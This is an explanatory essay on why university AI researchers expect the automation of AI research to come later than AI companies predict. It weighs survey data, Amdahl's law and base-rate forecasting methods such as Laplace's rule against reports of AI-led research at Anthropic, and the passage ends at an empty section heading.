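# Why academic AI researchers doubt that AI research will soon be automated

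## The question and who was asked

The automation of AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers, from coding and running experiments to choosing what to study, with little or no human help. The idea goes back at least to the mid-1960s, when the computer scientist I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than people would set off an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster. Leading AI companies are now planning for automated AI research. OpenAI, for instance, has announced that it wants a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) cite that goal in *When AI Builds AI*, their report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025.

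Many university researchers expect the automation of AI research to take longer than the leading AI companies predict, and some doubt it will happen in anything like the form the companies describe. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles.

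How seriously to take the academics' doubt depends on their reasons for it. Some may see a specific obstacle, such as machines being unable to tell a good research idea from a bad one, which is a claim that other people can check. Others may be doubtful because the field has so often promised too much. Still others may have entered a distant year in a survey without recording a reason, whether they had an excellent one or none. The question is which of these explains the academics' later dates.

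### What AI researchers do

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their daily work, and sorted the answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analyzing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. For example, a researcher might suspect that changing a model's architecture, the layout of its internal computations, would make it learn faster. Someone has to decide that this idea is worth testing before others, and then plan an experiment that could show it to be wrong. Running the experiment takes a good deal of engineering: writing the code, assembling a dataset, fixing bugs, and making the program efficient enough to run at scale. Someone also has to monitor the training run, which may occupy many machines at once, for faults. The researcher must then work out whether the results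 support the idea or have a more mundane explanation.

Owen's interviewees spent far more time on coding and monitoring than on high-level planning, yet they thought planning was crucial to a project's success. So even an accurate figure for the share of research tasks or hours that AI now handles can be a poor guide to how much of the progress AI is responsible for.

Companies often split AI research between two roles. According to Toner and colleagues, research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write and debug the code, manage the runs and build the datasets. The roles overlap in practice, and producing a new model also requires people to raise money, hire staff and keep the data centers running.

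The most detailed breakdown of AI R&D tasks so far is *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs by the tasks they involve, but its entry for computer scientists is too vague to help much here (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"). Epoch AI instead listed more than sixty tasks in six categories, and tried to separate any two tasks that machines might take over at very different times. The list describes work at the leading AI companies. A university group goes through a similar cycle, but probably does much less of some of these tasks, such as keeping large computer clusters running.

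### From assistance to the whole job

People who argue about automated AI research often mean different things by it. *Assistance* means a system helps a researcher do a task faster or better. *Automation of a single task* means the system does that task from start to finish, while people do the rest of the job. *Automation of the whole job* means no part of the research needs a person.

Epoch AI turned this into a scale from 0 to 5, which it applies to one task at a time:

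| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing |
| 1, marginal | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing a text |
| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person mostly drives and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
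| 5, autonomous | Does the task end to end with little or no human involvement |

An AI could score highly on many tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's whole job. Some of Owen's interviewees described their work in a way that suggested capable coding agents could take over about half of their hours. If AI did that half instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science which says that when a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at one half and *s* at ten, the whole becomes about 1.8 times faster. The limit on the speedup disappears only as *p* approaches 1. The formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it may overestimate how much AI would speed up research. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop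 thought that as AI takes over existing tasks, researchers will keep finding that progress requires new ones that AI cannot yet do.

The main sources use definitions from different points on this range. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, set a very demanding standard. They asked when "AI researcher" would become a fully automatable occupation, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Field and colleagues asked about systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models", a definition they kept broad to avoid leading their interviewees. Current systems already meet it. Two researchers could therefore answer these two questions with dates decades apart without disagreeing.

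Doubting that general AI will arrive soon is different from doubting that AI research will soon be automated. A machine that outperforms people at every task must also outperform them at AI research, but AI research could be automated much earlier than surgery or plumbing. Expecting general AI in 2060 therefore implies only that AI research will be automated by then.

### Where automation stands in late 2026

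Most of what outsiders know about automation inside AI companies comes from what the companies choose to publish. The most direct figure is in Anthropic's September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" here means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervised and approved the work.

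The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026), in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, described how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. Staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and arranged them in a tree with 378 categories at its finest level. Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of task and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or higher, and none was rated autonomous.

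Anthropic's own models produce the ratings, and a Claude grader may well share the blind spots of the Claude whose work it grades. The scale also has so few steps that a moderate improvement can move many tasks from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time, so the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect only a moderate improvement. But it is hard to see how grading quirks alone could produce a change of that size, and an outside evaluator has since found a real speedup.

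That evaluator is METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Globaia's summary, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mainly to AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at the company spoke of "signs of life". Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it warned that much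 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

At one of the leading companies, AI takes part in nearly all of the research work and leads about a quarter of it, and people still supervise everything. This proves wrong the researchers who expected AI to remain a modest coding aid, but not those who said in 2023 or 2025 that automating the whole job was a long way off.

### Who was asked

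Most of the evidence about what researchers expect comes from four sources. The first is the 2023 AI authors survey by Grace and colleagues. The second is a report on the future of AI research from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. The panel consisted of 24 experienced researchers, led by the society's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, and covered 17 topics (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The report also includes a survey of the society's wider community (AAAI, 2025). The third source is the set of interviews by Field and colleagues. The fourth is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), through which the Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts from experts in several fields and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

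| Source | Date | Population | Respondents | Academics | Asked for reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 AI authors survey, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Authors of recent papers at six leading AI venues | 2,778 | Share unknown; university and company authors both qualified | Rarely; mostly dates, probabilities and multiple choice |
| AAAI panel report, AAAI | March 2025 | The society's community, alongside the panel itself | 475 | 67% (corporate research: 19%) | The panel argues its case in chapters; the survey put set questions |
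| 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues | August–September 2025 | Researchers at AI companies, universities and elsewhere | 25 | 9 of 25 | Yes, at length |
| LEAP, Forecasting Research Institute | Monthly since June 2025 | Computer scientists, industry staff, economists, policy experts; also superforecasters and the public | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, 1,400 members of the public | 41 of 76 computer scientists are professors | Yes, in writing |

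The late dates in the 2023 survey come from people who publish AI research, wherever they work, so it is a mistake to call them all "academics", as discussions of AI timelines often come close to doing. The survey defined an AI author as anyone who had published peer-reviewed work in the previous year at one of six venues (the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR). A Google DeepMind scientist with a NeurIPS paper therefore qualified, while a professor who had published only elsewhere that year did not. The sample represents this population reasonably well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), the journal version of the study, found that most groups had responded at similar rates. The median respondent had spent five years in their area of AI, so the respondents are mostly not veterans of earlier disappointments,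 which makes long memories a weaker explanation for the late dates.

The AAAI respondents are closer to what people mean by academics, since two thirds gave a university as their main affiliation. About a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. About 170 people (36%) chose *AI Perception vs. Reality*, including about 115 from universities if academics took part in proportion. The percentages for that theme therefore describe the people who cared enough about it to answer.

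Only the interviews show clearly which views come from academics and why they hold them, and they included just nine academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five doctoral students, one of them in a neighboring field. These nine were also not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, whom they found by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", through workshops on related subjects, and through personal contacts and recommendations. A professor who had never thought about the automation of AI research was unlikely to be included, and one of the doctoral students suspected that most AI researchers have never thought about it. The interviews can therefore show what reasons thoughtful doubters give, but not how common each reason is among academics at large.

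LEAP has hundreds of experts and collected 1.7 million words of written explanation in its first three rounds, but two limitations keep it from resolving this difficulty. First, its "industry" group is much wider than the leading AI companies, which employ only 20 of its 76 members, even counting the chipmaker Nvidia. Computer scientists and industry staff made similar forecasts, but this is weak evidence about the gap between universities and those companies. Second, the first three rounds covered general AI progress, AI's use in science and its spread through society. The Forecasting Research Institute left AI research and development for a later round.

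## Two kinds of reason: a named obstacle and a past record

Suppose two professors doubt that machines will take over AI research before 2060. One doubts it because machines cannot tell good research ideas from bad ones, and the other because bold predictions about AI have so often failed. If an AI then starts to pick better experiments than its supervisors do, the first professor ought to reconsider the date, but the second need not, at least for a while.

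The professor who named an obstacle is making a *bottleneck argument*:

1. Automating AI research requires X (an ability, or a resource such as computing power).
2. AI does not have X, and current progress will not supply it soon.
3. So machines will not take over AI research soon.

A critic can reply that research doesn't require X, or that AI will soon have X. Once AI has X, the argument is no longer a reason for doubt. Other obstacles may remain, but each needs its own argument.

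The professor who was going by past failures is relying on *base-rate caution*:

1. Most predictions or projects of a certain kind have failed or run late.
2. The prediction that machines will soon take over AI research is of that kind, and nothing known about it makes it a clear exception.
3. So it will probably fail or run late too.

This argument doesn't depend on any missing ability, so no single technical advance can refute it. A critic has to dispute the record or argue that the prediction belongs in a different *reference class* (group of past cases).

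People often give both kinds of reason. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which automated AI research quickly leads to machines far more capable than people. The post objected that the slowest parts of research would hold back the rest, and it also appealed to Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. In the comments, one of the scenario's authors rejected the first objection because the forecast had already allowed for the slow parts, but agreed that Hofstadter's law was a reasonable criticism, because a forecast built up like a plan is probably optimistic in the way plans are.

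### The inside view and the outside view

The contrast goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out. A publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new novel can consider its plot and author, or can look up how many copies similar novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky thought people rely far too heavily on the details of the case, even when those details are scanty and unreliable.

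They later called the two approaches the inside view and the outside view. *Beware the 'inside view'* illustrates them with a textbook on decision making that Kahneman and several colleagues were writing in the 1970s. After a year's work, everyone on the team wrote down how long it would take to finish a draft, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert's own guess a few minutes earlier had been as hopeful as everyone else's. The team finished the book eight years later.

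The inside view failed because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to plan for. If a project faces twenty independent hazards, each with a 5% chance of striking, the chance that at least one strikes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A planner who considers the hazards one at a time can reasonably dismiss each one and still be wrong about the project. The outside view allows for hazards that nobody has thought of, because the record of earlier projects includes the delays such hazards caused.

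Bottleneck arguments are based on the inside view, and base-rate caution is based on the outside view. A company with a roadmap to an automated researcher is also taking the inside view, as is a professor who says the roadmap leaves out a step. Kahneman's planners reached hopeful forecasts this way, so his story is a good reason to distrust the company's date. It is much weaker evidence about the professor, whose forecast is pessimistic, because it gives little indication of whether people who look for obstacles tend to exaggerate them.

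It is also unclear how much the outside view can help here. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions, such as when a cure for leukemia will be found, have almost no useful precedents. The automation of AI research may well be another, since no field has yet automated its own research. Even where precedents exist, Kahneman treats the base rate as a starting point that should then be adjusted for evidence about the particular case. Caution based on base rates is easiest to defend when the cautious person is willing to make that adjustment.

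### A bottleneck in numbers

Amdahl's law shows how much difference one stubborn part of a job can make. Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 80 for coding and running experiments, and 20 for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI does the 80 days' work ten times faster, that work takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28. In the formula, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

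Thinking used to take a fifth of the project's time and now takes 71% of it (20 days out of 28). Even if the coding and the experiments took no time, the project would still need 20 days, so it can never go more than 5 times as fast as before.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speedup if AI is 10 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
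| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) made the original argument against trying to build much faster computers by linking many processors. He reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were "housekeeping", which had to be done one step at a time. He thought a special-purpose design might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit the speedup to between five and seven times. This is a model bottleneck argument because Amdahl identified the obstacle, gave its size and estimated how far it could be reduced.

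The arithmetic was right, but the obstacle often mattered less than it seemed to in 1967. In a note to a 2007 reprint of the paper, Justin Rattner of Intel explained that Amdahl had assumed a fixed problem size. When people gave parallel computers much larger problems, the sequential share became negligible and many processors could work together very efficiently.

Something similar could happen in AI research. If experiments become almost free, a team may run 50 of them instead of spending 20 days choosing the best one. Whether that would work depends on how far extra experiments can replace good judgment and whether there is enough computing power to run them.

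Toner and colleagues found that one of the main disagreements at the Georgetown workshop was over whether the parts of research that are hard to automate will stay that way. In one model, AI never manages certain parts, and those parts set the pace. In another, faster progress soon overcomes the parts that were hard to automate, and progress speeds up further. The formula can't show which model is right, because it assumes a fixed share of research that remains unautomated. Even a low limit on the speedup could allow a large change, since a field sped up fivefold would do five years' research in one.

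### A base rate in numbers

The simplest way to turn a record of failure into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose each year brings the same unknown chance of success, and that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. After *n* years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of *m* more failures in a row is

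(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1) as the chance of no success in those *m* years. The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2023, the year of the AI authors survey, it had gone 67 years without automating its own research. The chance of success in the following ten years comes out at 10/78, or about 13%. The chance reaches 50% after 68 years, in 2091.

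These figures depend heavily on when the counting starts. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, considers several starting points for a forecast of general AI. Laplace's rule, applied to four of them as of 2023, gives very different answers:

| Start | Reason for starting there | Chance of success by 2033 | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 29% | 2047 |
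| 1956 | AI became a research field | 13% | 2091 |
| 1945 | The first digital computer | 11% | 2102 |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 2.6% | 2397 |

The 50% date is always about as far in the future as the start date is in the past, so the choice of start date almost determines the forecast. The rule also gives the same dates for general AI and automated AI research, because neither has happened yet, even though automated AI research could come much earlier.

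Davidson points out a worse problem with Laplace's rule. Before any research has taken place, the rule puts the chance of success at 50% in the first year and 91% within the first ten years. If each trial lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Nobody should have thought in 1956 that general AI was almost certain by 1966, and a forecast that starts this high is still too high after decades of failure.

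Davidson refines this approach by starting with a more sensible chance. A *prior* is a probability held before looking at the evidence, and Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they use common sense and historical comparisons but no detailed knowledge of AI. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version the chance after *n* years of failure is 1/(*N* + *n*). Davidson's central value for *N* is 300. By the end of 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build general AI for 64 years, so the chance for the next year was 1/364 and the chance of general AI by the end of 2036 was about 4%. Laplace's rule gives 20% for the same period.

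With *N* at 300, the start date matters much less. Moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of general AI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%. *N* matters most, and it depends on what one compares AI with. Mathematicians have solved roughly 1 in 170 notable open conjectures per year. For ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, Davidson thinks anything from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 is defensible. That range gives a 0.5% to 12% chance of general AI by 2036.

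Davidson's central estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. It rises from 4% to 15% if the trials are increases in the computing power used to develop AI, because that computing power was growing quickly. After weighing the versions, Davidson settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

Seventy years without general AI is a weak reason for strong doubt, unless something else suggests that the task is extremely hard. With *N* at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance of success only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that anyone who puts the chance of general AI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mainly on a belief that it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years. The history of failed predictions about AI is a different record, and may justify more caution.

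Davidson's method also doesn't account for how close AI has come, which Davidson acknowledges as a weakness. This omission is serious by late 2026, because a year in which AI comes to lead a quarter of one company's research counts as one more failure, the same as 1974 does.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Doubters sometimes say that some unknown obstacle always turns up. This is base-rate caution, because the only evidence for it is that obstacles turned up before. It resembles a bottleneck argument but names no obstacle. It is a respectable argument. Kahneman's team, for example, could not have foreseen the divorces and illnesses that delayed the textbook. Even Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), which argues that AI is already speeding up its own development, acknowledges that an unanticipated barrier could stall the trend.

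But past obstacles have also tended to be temporary. Amdahl noted in the same 1967 paper that engineers can rarely foresee how they will get past the current bottleneck, yet they had got past each one so far. Doubters therefore need some reason to think that an obstacle will last a long time, not just that one will appear.

Researchers who say that current systems lack creativity are naming an obstacle, but so vaguely that no result could count against the claim. If an AI produces a surprising proof, they can always reply that it wasn't *real* creativity. To make the claim testable, someone has to say what a creative system would do that current systems can't.

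Anthropic tried to measure its Claude models' "research taste", the judgment used in choosing what to pursue. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did 64% of the time.

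Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so these figures do not show that Claude has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. A doubter could fairly reject the test for that reason. But a doubter who has an obstacle in mind should be able to propose a better test, perhaps one that picks moments at random and tries both the researcher's suggestion and Claude's.

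Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers or computing power help only as far as the work can be divided, coordinated and combined. If AI companies had far more AI researchers than they could coordinate, poor coordination would hold them back. One could test this by checking whether much larger teams of AI agents get much more done.

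A date given without a reason is the hardest answer to classify. A respondent to the 2023 AI authors survey who entered "2090" may have made something like Laplace's calculation, thought that AI still needed three breakthroughs at about twenty years each, or picked a number that felt right. It would be wrong to count such an answer as general caution merely because the respondent named no obstacle.

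### Telling them apart

When respondents explain their doubt, it helps to check whether they say what would change their minds. Someone with a bottleneck in mind can usually describe an observation that would, such as an AI choosing a research question by itself and producing a result that other researchers build on. Someone going by the past record is more likely to ask for a better record, such as several correct company forecasts in a row. A respondent who says "I'll believe it when I see it" names no evidence short of the event itself, which suggests that they don't have a particular obstacle in mind.

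A second sign is whether doubters change their forecast, even slightly, when the obstacle they named is overcome. Suppose the 20 days of slow work in the earlier example consist of 10 days choosing ideas and 10 days waiting for results. An AI that chose ideas instantly would raise the limit on the speedup from 5 times to 10 times, but no further, because the waiting would remain. A doubter who had named both problems could reasonably change the date only a little. A doubter who names a new obstacle each time an old one is overcome, and never changes the date, is more suspicious, because the date probably wasn't based on the named obstacles.

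This sign is hard to apply because both sides can explain away surprises. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as evidence of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software tools. When AI masters a task, the doubters can reply that the task was unusually easy to describe and check. Any of these explanations may be correct, so the sign is most useful when people have said beforehand how much weight they give an obstacle.

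Part of the LessWrong critic's doubt about AI 2027 evidently never depended on the details of the argument. The critic was unusually open about this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, admitting to having misunderstood parts of the scenario's model. The critic still had trouble accepting its very high speedups, but allowed that this could be a failure of intuition.

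The third sign is whether the forecast stays the same when the question is reworded, since rewording doesn't change an obstacle. If a respondent's date shifts by decades between two wordings that mean nearly the same thing, as typical answers did in the 2023 survey, the respondent probably has no settled reason of either kind. A stable date is less informative, because it could equally come from a firm view about an obstacle or about the historical record.

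The wording of a question can also affect which kind of reason people give. Kahneman and Tversky noted that when experts estimate what a new product will cost to develop, they tend to add up its components. They are more likely to think of how other projects overran if asked by what percentage the product will exceed its budget. Similarly, a researcher will probably list obstacles if asked "What can't AI do yet?" and think of failed predictions if asked "How often do forecasts like this come true?" An interviewer who asks only about obstacles may therefore overestimate how much doubters rely on them.

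## What the 2023 survey of AI authors shows

The 2023 survey of AI authors is the largest source of forecasts of when AI research will be automated, but it contains very little about respondents' reasons. The forecasts still offer some clues, because Grace and colleagues asked randomly chosen groups similar questions with different wordings. A forecast based on a definite obstacle shouldn't change much with the wording, but many of these forecasts did.

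### How the survey worked

The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, after similar ones in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at the six venues in 2022, and found working email addresses for 18,459. The invitation described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to avoid especially attracting people with strong views about AI risk. They offered $50 or an equivalent reward, after a pilot showed that payment brought in more responses. Of those invited, 2,778 people (15%) answered at least one question.

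The survey took about 16 minutes, so most questions went to only a random subset of respondents. Grace and colleagues used 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They used 774 answers about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions.

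For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person had the same format throughout. The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an earlier survey, which Grace and colleagues kept for consistency.

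Grace and colleagues then turned the answers into a single date:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve, *F*(*t*), gives the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years. They used the gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, and chose those numbers to make the sum of the squared errors, Σ(*pᵢ* − *F*(*tᵢ*))², as small as possible.
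2. For every future year, they took the average of all respondents' probabilities.
3. They reported the year in which this average reached 50%.

Some people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues coded as 100 million years, so averaging the years directly would have been useless. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found in the raw data that the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. With fewer than 400 people answering, about three answers of "never" would produce that mean, so few of them seem to have thought FAOL impossible.

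Averaging probabilities has its own weakness when respondents fall into two camps. Suppose 50 respondents are sure FAOL will arrive by 2070, and another 50 are sure it won't arrive before 2170. The average stays at 50% for a hundred years, and one person changing sides can move the reported date by a century. The real answers were somewhat like this, with Adamczewski finding a large cluster of respondents near 0% and another near 100% for the years 2080 and 2100. The FAOL date is therefore a poor guide to what a typical respondent believed.

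### The dates

| Milestone | Year in which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune an existing language model (adjust it by further training) from a one-sentence instruction | 2028 or earlier |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 |
| Investigate a given question and write a paper that such a conference could accept | 2042 |
| HLMI: every task | 2047 |
| "AI researcher" becomes a fully automatable occupation | Between 2050 and 2116 |
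| FAOL: every occupation | 2116 |

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues gave the dates for replicating a paper and writing one as 12 and 19 years from 2023. They put the "AI researcher" date on a chart but didn't print the year. It comes after the date for surgeons, which comes after the 2050 date for solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

The date for full automation of labor (FAOL) depends on whichever job is automated last. The "AI researcher" date bears more directly on the automation of AI research, but people quoting the survey can't easily cite it.

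AI Impacts noted that that date was a quarter of a century earlier than in the 2022 survey. Laplace's rule, starting from 1956, would have delayed the forecast date by two years, because another year had passed without success. So the respondents can't have relied only on the field's long record of failure. They were probably reacting to recent progress, including the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys.

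The table also shows a gap of at least eight years between a machine that can write an acceptable paper and one that can replace an AI researcher. A person supplies the research question for the paper-writing machine, so respondents might give dates like these if they thought machines would be much better at testing ideas than at having them. But the different standards in the two questions could be enough to explain the gap. The paper only has to be good enough for a conference, and the task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build such a system within a year. To automate the occupation, machines must be better and cheaper than human researchers.

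### Tasks and jobs

The "AI researcher" date is later than the HLMI date, even though HLMI includes every task in AI research. The FAOL date is 69 years after the HLMI date, although the two should be about the same.

Different people answered the two sets of questions, so no individual necessarily held contradictory beliefs. But differences between the groups are a poor explanation for the result, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random to large groups and found a gap of more than sixty years between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts in all three surveys.

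The gap could reflect a real difference between tasks and jobs. Respondents may take a "task" to be a small, well-defined piece of work, and an "occupation" to include the work of coordinating those pieces, such as deciding what to do next or noticing that a plan has stopped working. On this reading, the late dates for jobs reflect a sensible bottleneck argument that machines will do the parts of a job long before they can do the whole. But the HLMI question covers *every* task, and deciding what to do next is also a task, so it is hard to see how a careful reader of both definitions could put them 69 years apart.

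The alternative is a *framing effect*, a change in people's answers that comes from the wording of a question rather than its content. Based on pretests of the questions, Grace and colleagues thought that respondents might imagine physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks. That might help explain the FAOL date, but not the "AI researcher" date, because AI researchers work at a computer. Grace and colleagues also suggested that respondents had estimated when employers would let machines do a job instead of when machines *could* do it. This could affect any occupation, although the instructions included "Think feasibility, not adoption."

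The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the others may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Unlike the HLMI group, the FAOL group first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated and then name a job that would be among the last to go, so they had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all jobs. This may have made their answers more thoughtful, or just pushed them toward a late date.

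None of these explanations works equally well for every job. The respondents who gave late dates for AI researchers also gave dates for truck drivers, which averaged about 2035. If the word "occupation" or the fear of a disaster had pushed every answer far into the future, the dates for truck drivers should have been late too. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Framing probably accounts for a good part of it, but something about AI research in particular seems to have made respondents expect a later date.

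### How researchers saw their own job

The best evidence for this is that respondents expected machines to take longer to replace AI researchers than surgeons, even though surgery requires delicate physical work on a living patient and a mistake can be fatal. The same group estimated dates for both jobs, under the same definition and in the same format, so the wording can't easily explain the difference.

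Other written answers in the survey suggest a similar attitude. Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs that respondents had named as among the last to be automated, and the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. This O\*NET category includes computer scientists, programmers and mathematicians. The life, physical and social sciences came next with 77, followed by healthcare practitioners with 56 and management with 49. Even the leading category was a minority choice, since 774 people went on to estimate a date for FAOL.

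Respondents may have had good reason to expect their own work to be automated late. They know which parts of AI research are hard, whereas most of them know surgery only as outsiders. Some may also have reasoned that people will need AI researchers until everything else has been automated, which would almost necessarily put that job last. But people in any profession are likely to see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's, and perhaps to overrate its importance, so a survey of surgeons might well put surgery last. Without the respondents' reasons, there is no way to tell how much of the late date comes from knowledge and how much from this bias.

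The question about AI researchers was also the one people skipped most often. In the version that asked for years, 90.3% of those who saw it answered, compared with an average of 96% across the survey. Perhaps some people found the question uncomfortable or didn't know what to answer. But the missing answers can't have changed the result much. Even if everyone who skipped the question would have given a very late date, the true median would be only at about the 55th percentile of the answers received.

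### Asking for years or for probabilities

The format of the question also affected the answers. Respondents all read the same definition of HLMI but were randomly assigned to answer in years or in probabilities. The group that gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the group that gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't know which format was more accurate, so they averaged the two, which gave 2047.

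Adamczewski gives the median raw answers, before any curve fitting:

| | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 for FAOL) |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10%, 30% and 50% |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0%, 2% and 10% |

The typical respondent in the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, while the typical respondent in the second group gave it 30%. One likely cause is that people take hints from the numbers in the question. Anyone who has to name a year for a 90% chance must treat HLMI as nearly certain at some point, while someone who sees "10 years" can enter a low number. Most of the answers are also round numbers, as one would expect from quick estimates.

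In both formats, though, respondents predicted FAOL much later than HLMI, so the format can't explain the gap between tasks and jobs. The earliest and latest answers differ so much because the effect of the format adds to the effect of asking about jobs rather than tasks. Respondents who gave years for HLMI typically put the 50% point in the early 2040s, while those who gave probabilities for FAOL typically put the chance at only 10% by 2073.

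The dates respondents give depend on how the question is worded, which is some evidence against the idea that they rest on settled reasons. Respondents may still have real reasons for doubt, because a person can be quite sure about an obstacle and have no idea how long it will take to overcome. The instability is therefore a stronger reason to distrust the dates than to dismiss the doubts behind them.

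### How much thought went into the answers

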